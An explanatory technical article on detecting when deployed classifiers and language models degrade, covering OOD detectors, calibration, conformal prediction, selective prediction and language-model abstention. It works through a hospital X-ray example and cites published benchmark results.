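Large pretrained networks learn far more than one task requires. A network trained on a huge variety of images has probably learned to tell cats from dogs, whether or not the current task needs it. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted detectors to such networks' features of unlabelled familiar images, without changing the networks' weights. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and the similar CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.943, close to the results of networks that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. As the networks got larger, plain Mahalanobis distance caught up with a much more complicated detector.

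Some reported failures also come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos. The memos were in its training data, so scoring them as familiar was correct. Removing the memos from the training data and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. Even so, across 19 correctly built tests, a classifier trained on labelled OOD examples separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

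Larger networks do not remove the problem entirely. In the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and real detectors did worse. Barkley and colleagues got their 0.943 with a DINOv3 network, but on Fi-ImageNet-1k, a much larger DINOv3 network missed 64% of the images even with the best of the 21 detectors. Pretraining therefore answers the objection for inputs that clearly differ from the training data, but much less well for inputs that resemble it.

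### When detection is possible in theory

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also examines when a detector can learn without examples of OOD data, extending work by Fang and colleagues from 2022. The algorithm receives samples of familiar data and some general facts about the possible OOD data. OOD detection is learnable if the algorithm can, with high probability, get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate. It is uniformly learnable if one can also say in advance how many samples will be enough.

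Fang and colleagues showed that no detector can be perfect if familiar and OOD inputs overlap. They also showed that ruling out overlap doesn't make detection uniformly learnable with rules of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that ruling out overlap is not enough even with unlimited samples and any rule at all, and worked out which further assumptions help:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
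|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum size separates familiar from OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| The density of the familiar or the OOD data has a known limit on how sharply it can change | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| The familiar region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
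| The familiar region is convex and the familiar data have a probability density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

The case with a gap shows how such a proof works. If OOD inputs never come within a distance τ of familiar ones, then no point within τ of a training example can be OOD. The detector accepts those points and flags everything else, so it never accepts an OOD input. As training examples accumulate, it flags fewer familiar inputs.

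Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often meet conditions like these, which would explain why detectors work as well as they do. But the gap has to exist in the space the detector uses. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, yet the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks put them in the same place. An engineer also cannot measure the gap for inputs that have not arrived yet.

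### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect OOD detector would not identify which of the classifier's answers are wrong. The classifier may correctly read an X-ray with unusual contrast from a new scanner because the chest is obviously healthy. It may also miss a small tumour hidden behind a rib in an ordinary image from the old scanner. At release, nearly all of the 50 images a day that it gets wrong are similar to its training images, because its inputs have not yet changed.

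Krumpl and colleagues tested how well OOD detectors separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. MSP had an AUROC of 0.848, while a detector based on distance to the nearest training images reached only 0.632. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored 0.500, the same as guessing, although it ranked second of the 21 methods at detecting OOD images. MSP ranked among the lower methods at OOD detection, partly because it tends to confuse difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

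Video classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), MSP predicted errors better than the energy score on three of four human-action datasets, by 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC, and about equally well on the fourth. An engineer who picks a detector for its OOD results may therefore get a worse predictor of errors.

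### What one flag is worth

OOD inputs are usually rare, so each flag is less reliable than one would expect from the benchmarks. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 daily images are OOD. The detector catches 6 of them and flags 5% of the other 990, raising about 50 false alarms. Only 6 of its roughly 56 flags are correct, or about 11%.

In symbols, let π be the share of images that are OOD, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake. Then:

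share of flags that are right = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

For half the flagged images to be OOD while the detector still catches 6 of the 10, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also catch fewer OOD images. A radiologist may be able to review 56 flagged images a day, but this would catch few of the mistakes on familiar images. If the false alarms are unrelated to whether the answer is right, as with GRAM, they will include only about one in twenty of those mistakes.

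### When a rising flag rate is useful

The total number of flags can be informative even when most of them are wrong. The expected flag rate is:

flag rate = f(1 − π) + tπ

With f at 5% and t at 60%, each extra percentage point of OOD images raises the flag rate by 0.55 points. If the false alarm rate stays constant, a lasting rise in the flag rate means that more OOD images are arriving.

Suppose the classifier's decline comes from a new group of patients. Their share of the images grows by one percentage point a week, and the classifier misreads 25% of their X-rays instead of 5%, so the overall error rate rises by 0.2 points a week. The hospital normally sees about 389 flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 19 from chance alone. In the second week it would expect about 58 extra flags, or three standard deviations. It could therefore detect the change from the flag rate within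 about two weeks, whereas a check that needs the error rate to rise by a full point would detect it only on day 35. Tests that compare whole batches of inputs can also use this kind of change.

This works only if the detector is more likely to flag the new images than the old ones. If t equals f, the flag rate stays at 5% however many unfamiliar images arrive. Similarly, dogs would hardly have changed the rate for the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. If t is lower than f, as it may be for the surgical instruments, the flag rate falls as more unfamiliar images arrive.

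The model and the threshold also have to stay the same. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the match between training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC. The hospital would therefore need to set a new threshold and test the detector again each time it retrained the classifier.

A rise in flags, like any other input alarm, is only a reason to check accuracy. The hospital could do this by having radiologists read a sample of the flagged images and comparing their answers with the classifier's.

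## Checking each answer: uncertainty estimation

Uncertainty estimation tries to attach a trustworthy probability to each answer, whereas an OOD detector scores each image. If these probabilities fell along with accuracy, their average would be a good health indicator, because the hospital could compute it every day without labels from radiologists.

### Ambiguous images and gaps in training

An answer can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatory uncertainty, or data uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the input. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray may be an early infection or a fold of skin, and experienced radiologists disagree about it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* represents this uncertainty by keeping the whole spread of human labels for each image instead of a single "right" one. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, arises when an X-ray is clear but the training set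 contained too few like it for the classifier to learn what it shows. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, trace the distinction to engineers' work on risk and reliability. More training data reduces model uncertainty, but it doesn't make an ambiguous X-ray any clearer.

Training several copies of a classifier from different random starting points helps to separate the two. Suppose the hospital trains four. For the faint shadow, all four give a 50% chance of "abnormal". For a child's X-ray, two copies give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, but only the child's X-ray makes the copies disagree. A common measure of that disagreement is:

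model uncertainty = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Here p is one copy's probability of "abnormal", and H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for a certainty. For the faint shadow the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the child's X-ray it is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

Model uncertainty should grow as a classifier leaves its area of competence, because few training examples there constrain what the copies learn, so the copies can differ. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a model fitted to one stretch of a sine wave. The model's predicted error bars widen outside that stretch, where its predictions go wrong. Data uncertainty need not rise, since a new group of patients may have X-rays as clear as the old group's. A blurrier scanner, however, could raise both kinds of uncertainty.

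### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right, is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. This is one invented day's work for the X-ray classifier, at release and again at functional failure:

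| Confidence band | Images | Average confidence | Right answers expected | Right at release | Right on day 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 30 | 31 | 25 |
| 70–90% | 100 | 80% | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| 90–100% | 850 | 98% | 833 | 833 | 820 |
| All | 1,000 | 94.3% | 943 | 950 | 920 |

At release, the expected and actual counts differ by 1, 6 and 0 images, a total of 7 in 1,000, so the ECE is 0.7 percentage points. On day 105, they differ by 5, 5 and 13 images, a total of 23, so the ECE is 2.3 points.

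The example assumes the worst case, in which confidence does not change, so someone monitoring average confidence would see 94.3% throughout. The ECE rises, but computing it requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a perfectly calibrated model, with an ECE of zero, can still be uninformative. If 800 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays are normal, a program that calls every image normal with 80% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses every abnormal one. Confidence must also rank right answers above wrong ones, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

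### Four methods and what they cost

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. Engineers divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before converting the logits to probabilities:

p_c = exp(ℓ_c / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides the logits by the T that gives the correct labels of a held-out set the highest probability. For the earlier X-ray with logits of 6 and 2, setting T = 2 gives logits of 3 and 1 and lowers confidence from 98% to 88%. The answer is still "normal", because dividing by T never changes which logit is largest. The method needs perhaps a few hundred labelled images and almost no computing. It assumes that the model will be as overconfident in service as it was on the held-out set.

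In a deep ensemble, engineers average the probabilities from several networks, like the four copies above. Five networks need five times as much compute and storage as one. The method relies on the networks giving different answers where training data is missing. But networks trained on the same mislabelled images may all make the same mistake.

A Bayesian last layer gets some of this variety with less computation. Engineers use a single network to compute the features, but replace the fixed weights in the final layer with a probability distribution over weights that suit the training data. For each new image, they draw, say, twenty sets of weights and average the answers. Because the last layer is small, this takes little more computation than running the network once. However, it only works if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features, and images of dogs did not in the network trained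 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a probability. Suppose the hospital wants the set to contain the right label 98% of the time:

1. It collects 999 labelled X-rays that the classifier did not train on.
2. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 980th smallest, since 98% of (999 + 1) is 980. Say this is 0.87.
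4. For each new X-ray, it keeps every label whose score would be 0.87 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 13%.

An image with probabilities of 98% and 2% gets one label, and an image with 70% and 30% gets both. The method takes little computation, and the 98% guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, though a poor one will produce many two-label sets. The guarantee assumes that new images and the 999 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It is also an average over all images, so the sets could include the correct label 99% of the time for adults and 90% for children.

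Shift breaks that assumption without any visible sign. In the day-105 column above, 30 answers with over 90% confidence are wrong, so at least 30 of the 1,000 sets leave out the right label. At most 97% of the sets therefore contain it, below the promised 98%. Confidence has not changed, so there are no more two-label sets than before. A common remedy is to reweight the labelled images to resemble the new ones, which requires knowing how the inputs have changed.

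### How calibration holds up under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table gives the ECE on the median version and the level that the worst quarter of versions exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
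|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. The Bayesian last layer hardly improved on the plain network. On an ad-click prediction task, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction.

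In some newer networks, calibration error can fall even as accuracy gets worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image classifiers with extensive pretraining were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. As distortion increased, their accuracy fell but so did their ECE, because the usual drift towards overconfidence cancelled out the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of these networks, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs, but raised that of another, EVA, by 0.034 under the strongest distortion. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on pictures of skin lesions, a case more relevant to a hospital, calibration worsened along with accuracy, as in older networks.

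*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite pictures with five levels of artificial cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, and almost every network became more overconfident as the cloud thickened. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the growing overconfidence. Each ensemble was five small classifiers on top of the same frozen network, so their predictions could differ less than those of five separate networks. A Gaussian process, used as a kind of Bayesian last layer, roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

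A network's calibration score at release was also a poor predictor of its calibration later. The ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clear pictures had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking at the third level of cloud, so engineers who care about calibration under shift need to test it on shifted data.

### How far confidence falls when accuracy falls

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, compared the fall in accuracy with the fall in confidence. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog", from some of the types within each category, then tested them on types missing from training. The right answer was still "dog", so this is a covariate shift, and the photographs were clear. Across 22 pairings of network and dataset, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points and average confidence by only 2 to 16. For example, one network's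 accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

In these results, confidence fell by between 0.2 and 0.45 points for each point of accuracy lost. Confidence fell more when images were visibly damaged. When Su and colleagues corrupted familiar images until accuracy dropped as much as it had on the unfamiliar types, confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the unfamiliar types.

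If these ratios also held for small declines, which the experiment doesn't show, the X-ray classifier's average confidence would have fallen by 0.4 to 0.9 points by day 75, when it has lost 2.1 points of accuracy. With confidence spread as in the table of bands, chance moves a weekly average of 7,000 images by only about 0.1 points, so the hospital could detect the fall in time. But it could not tell how serious the fall was. A one-point drop in confidence might mean a loss of 1.6 points of accuracy if the images were visibly degraded, which is within the hospital's 3-point margin, or nearly 5 points if they showed an unfamiliar kind of patient, which is well outside it.

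Confidence also becomes less useful for judging single answers. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the four main groups of data and by 0.05 on the fourth, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

To some extent, engineers can build a model so that its confidence falls when its accuracy does. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, calibration on new types stayed much better for categories that had many types in training, such as "dog", which had 117. Raising the number of types per category from one to four, with the number of images held constant, cut the gap in expected calibration error between familiar and unfamiliar types from 31 points to 23. Pretraining on a larger set of photographs also helped, because confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2 while accuracy fell by about as much as before. The training method in *Do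 Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) was tested on a language model fine-tuned on one set of questions and evaluated on three others, where it cut calibration error by 31% on average compared with the next-best method.

Some kinds of pretraining may make confidence scores less likely to fall when the input degrades. In the satellite experiment, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had features that changed less under corruption than those of networks pretrained on everyday photographs, yet they lost just as much useful information. On images whose features had shifted a lot, they made errors with over 90% confidence 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the other networks. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that their pretraining rewarded features that are insensitive to disturbances, though the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, making features insensitive to cloud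 can keep the confidence score high even when cloud makes the answer wrong.

### Language models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which takes almost no extra computation if the provider reveals the token probabilities. But this measures how likely the exact wording is. The probability of a fact is split among its possible wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, I think", so a well-known fact can get a low score merely because there are many ways to state it.

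*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that standard pretraining should still calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers, at least on questions like those in its training data. Its theory gives no reason to expect this calibration after reinforcement learning, or when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and both conditions apply to most current models.

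A simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

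Models can also state similar confidence but differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated average confidence of 97.9% and 97.8%, but the first was right 97.1% of the time and the second only 84.3%.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine. That is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were poorly calibrated. They were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other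 70.

Semantic entropy avoids both the wording problem and the need to trust a stated number. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) sets out the steps. The user samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. The user then computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_i p(C_i) log p(C_i)

Here p(C_i) is the share of probability in group i, which can be approximated by the fraction of answers that fall in that group. If seven of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney, the entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero.

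The method assumes that wrong answers vary. Generating ten answers also takes ten times the computing of generating one, plus up to 45 pairwise comparisons of meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Results depend heavily on the questions. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, though that paper promotes a rival method that combines it with 30 other signals.

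### Errors that repeat

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses a mistake the model makes almost every time. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a question it always gets right.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated the errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from those that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 on varying errors and 0.63 on repeated ones. When the model was asked whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on repeated ones. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based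 Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports repeated errors in a similar model, which gave identical wording in all ten samples for about 12% of its false answers.

These are small models by current standards, but size may not help. In the two model families that Tan and colleagues examined, which went up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many that repeated. If this pattern holds, sampling would miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

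A different model can catch some of the errors that one model repeats. A larger model from another family repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model repeated one. Adding the second model's internal activations to a trained error detector raised its AUROC on Llama's repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

That remedy is weakest when a model's knowledge goes out of date. If a tax rate changes after training ends, the model will tend to give the old rate every time, with high confidence and no semantic entropy. Another model trained on the same year's documents will probably give the same outdated answer.

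### Recalibrating on recent labels

If confidence no longer matches accuracy, the hospital can have radiologists label a sample of recent X-rays and fit a new temperature to them, without changing the classifier. This takes days, compared with 30 days for retraining. Good evidence supports this approach when only the inputs have changed. Su and colleagues found that a temperature fitted to familiar types reduced one network's ECE on unfamiliar types only from 21.7 to 17.8 points, whereas one fitted to the unfamiliar types closed most of the gap.

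On day 105, a suitable temperature would lower the classifier's average confidence from 94.3% to about 92%. But the classifier would still misclassify the same 80 images a day and fail its requirement. Its confidence scores would not rank its answers any better either, because with two classes a single temperature leaves their order unchanged.

Recalibration helps much less when the right answers themselves change. Suppose the recycling app is right 97% of the time, with 97% confidence on every photograph, and one photograph in ten shows a yoghurt pot. The council then moves yoghurt pots to another bin. The app now gets nearly all of them wrong, and its overall accuracy drops to about 87%. A temperature fitted to recent labels lowers its confidence to 87% on every photograph. Its ECE is close to zero again, but its confidence is now too low for glass bottles and still far too high for yoghurt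 pots. Only retraining or a separate rule for yoghurt pots will fix that.

The labels also have to come from after the rule change. A sample that includes labels from before the change mixes two sets of right answers, and the fitted confidence will match neither. The new temperature will be out of date after the next rule change.

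## Declining to answer: selective prediction

A confidence score is useful only if somebody acts on it. With selective prediction, the hospital's classifier could send X-rays it classifies with low confidence to a radiologist, who would catch some of its mistakes. Counting the X-rays it declines each day also takes almost no effort, so the count might serve as an indicator of the classifier's health.

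### When declining is worth the cost

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs c, the price of a radiologist's time. If the classifier's preferred label has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer when:

1 − p < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, after Chao K. Chow, who studied machine recognition of printed characters in the 1950s. If a radiologist's reading costs a fifth as much as an error, c is 0.2 and the classifier should answer only when p is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond that. The classifier should answer at both 88% and 96%, for example. With two labels, p is never below 50%, so a classifier should never decline if c is above 0.5.

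In practice, different errors are rarely equally harmful. Let q be the probability that an X-ray is abnormal, and suppose that declining, which means a person has to read the X-ray, has a loss of 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed abnormality 50. Answering "normal" has an expected loss of 50q, which is below 1 only if q is under 2%. Answering "abnormal" has an expected loss of 5(1 − q), which is below 1 only if q is over 80%. The classifier should therefore decline when q is between 2% and 80%.

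The rule depends on accurate probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. An overconfident classifier, for example, will answer many cases that it should decline. Engineers can avoid relying on the stated probabilities by choosing the threshold based on measured errors.

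### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe the result of any threshold:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

At release, the X-ray classifier gets 50 of its 1,000 daily images wrong. If the threshold makes it decline 100 images, including 30 of those 50, it answers the other 900 and gets 20 wrong. Its coverage is then 90%, and its selective risk falls from 5% to 2.2%. To catch the 30 errors, the radiologists also read 70 images that the classifier would have got right.

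A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. If the classifier declined images at random, the curve would be flat at 5%. If it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, it could decline exactly the 50 images it would get wrong and answer the other 950 correctly.

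Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break down the gap between a real curve and this perfect one by cause. The causes are ambiguous images, a model too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks answers badly, too little data for setting the threshold, imperfect training, and distribution shift. In their experiments, temperature scaling made confidence more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged, because it barely changes the order in which the classifier declines cases. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging several networks changes that order.

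### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability:

1. Collect labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle. Count the cases above it, m, and the errors among them, k.
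3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound b is the solution of:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer in m answers if the true error rate is b. With δ at 5%, if the true rate were above b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be less than 5%. With 20 errors in 900 answers, b is 3.2%, but with 200 errors in 9,000 answers, which is the same measured rate, b falls to 2.5%. Each extra threshold the method tries is another chance of a lucky result, so it divides δ by the number of thresholds.

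In a 2017 test on ImageNet, the network ResNet-50 could decline to answer, with a target error rate of 2% on the images it did answer and a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability. It answered 59% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong, where an answer was right if the correct category was among the network's top five guesses. When only the top guess counted, it answered 26% of the images under the same target.

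Such guarantees are hard to obtain from small labelled samples. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied the same kind of bound to a classifier that was 93% accurate on small photographs, with a target error of 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, a threshold on the entropy of the classifier's probabilities gave 85% coverage and a measured error of 2.05%. With 250 images, no threshold based on distance in feature space could meet the target. Because the experiment compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, each had to pass a very strict test. Even a threshold with no errors needs at least 171 accepted images to pass it.

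Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not cover arbitrary distribution shift. If the hospital starts treating a new group of patients, it will need new labelled images to restore the guarantee, unless it has verified what kind of shift occurred. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for conformal prediction.

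### Two ways for the classifier to drift

Suppose drift adds 30 errors a day, all on images that the classifier used to answer correctly. Without declining, it would now get 80 images wrong, which is the hospital's limit. With declining, the outcome depends on how confident the classifier is in the new errors:

| | At release | All new errors doubtful | Half doubtful, half confident | All new errors confident |
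|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images declined | 100 | 130 | 115 | 100 |
| Images answered | 900 | 870 | 885 | 900 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Selective risk | 2.2% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

If all 30 fall below the threshold, patients get hardly any more wrong answers, and the radiologists' extra workload shows that something has changed. The system normally declines about 700 images a week, with a standard deviation of about 25 from chance. If errors rise by 0.2 percentage points a week, it would decline about 77 extra images in the sixth week, or three standard deviations. The hospital could therefore notice the problem more than a month before the day-75 deadline for starting a repair.

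If the classifier is confident in all 30, the hospital gets neither benefit. Selective risk rises from 2.2% to 5.6% while the classifier still declines 100 images, so the failure is silent. Both versions would still meet the 8% limit if the hospital applied it only to the images the classifier answers. But a hospital that pays radiologists to take the hardest cases would probably want a lower limit, such as 3%.

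The radiologists' readings provide a label for every declined image without extra work, but they do not solve the problem. With doubtful errors, the radiologists would find that the classifier's preferred label was wrong on 60 of 130 declined images, up from 30 of 100. With confident errors, they would still find 30 of 100, because all the new mistakes are on images that nobody reads.

Real drift probably lies between these extremes. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, confidence fell much less than accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classifiers got further from perfect ranking as photographs became more distorted, and also when a cancer detector was given images from a different hospital. They describe such classifiers as "over-confidently wrong".

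The count can also rise without any loss of accuracy. Slightly noisier images might push 30 correct answers below the threshold, giving the radiologists more work without making the classifier's remaining answers less accurate. A lasting rise in the rate of declining is still a good reason to check accuracy, but a steady rate is no evidence that accuracy has held up.

### Who still gets the wrong answers

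Declining to answer can lower the average error rate while doing little for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

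Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the classifiers declined more cases. For the worst-off group in the X-ray data, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. For the worst-off group in a set of celebrity portraits, it fell, because the classifier's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong. On a language task, halving the share of cases answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group.

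The hospital's figures could hide the same pattern. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 daily images show patients like these, and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong, 15 with high confidence. If it declines 20 of the 100, including the other five errors, it answers 80 and gets 15 wrong. The error rate for these patients falls only from 20% to 19%, while the rate for everyone else falls from 3.3% to 0.6%. The overall selective risk is still 2.2%.

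Jones and colleagues found that declining to answer helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. That training method requires a group label for each training example, and hospitals do not always have these labels.

### When there are too few people to ask

Radiologists have to read the images the model declines. If they have time for only 100 a day, the version of drift in which every new error is doubtful creates a backlog that grows by 30 images a day. The hospital could prevent this by lowering the threshold so that the model answers 30 more images a day. But the model is wrong on 60 of the 130 doubtful images, so if those 30 are typical, about 14 more wrong answers will reach patients each day and selective risk will rise to about 3.8%.

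One solution is to choose a threshold that limits how often the system declines to answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes bounded abstention, which minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of declined cases below a cap. A later version limits the share separately for positive and negative cases.

If the system always declines the 100 least confident images, though, the number declined is useless as a health indicator because it can never rise. The hospital would have to track the threshold instead, which is the confidence of the hundredth least confident image. That figure falls if more images become doubtful.

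### Language models that should say "I don't know"

A language model can decline to answer in ordinary words, which researchers call abstention. It has more reasons to do so than an image classifier, because some questions have no good answer. For example, if an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, there is no good answer without the dog's weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing details, false premises or answers that nobody knows. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Averaged over the datasets, the models abstained on 43% to 71% of the questions where they should have.

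Model size had almost no effect on how often models abstained. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of these questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models that had been trained further to reason step by step with their originals. The abstention rate fell from 66% to 46% in one and from 71% to 43% in the other, even though both became more accurate on answerable questions. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

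These models are now old, but the problem remains in recent ones. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question had an option to abstain. In one version the right answer was among the options, and in the other a wrong answer replaced it:

| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed |
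|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
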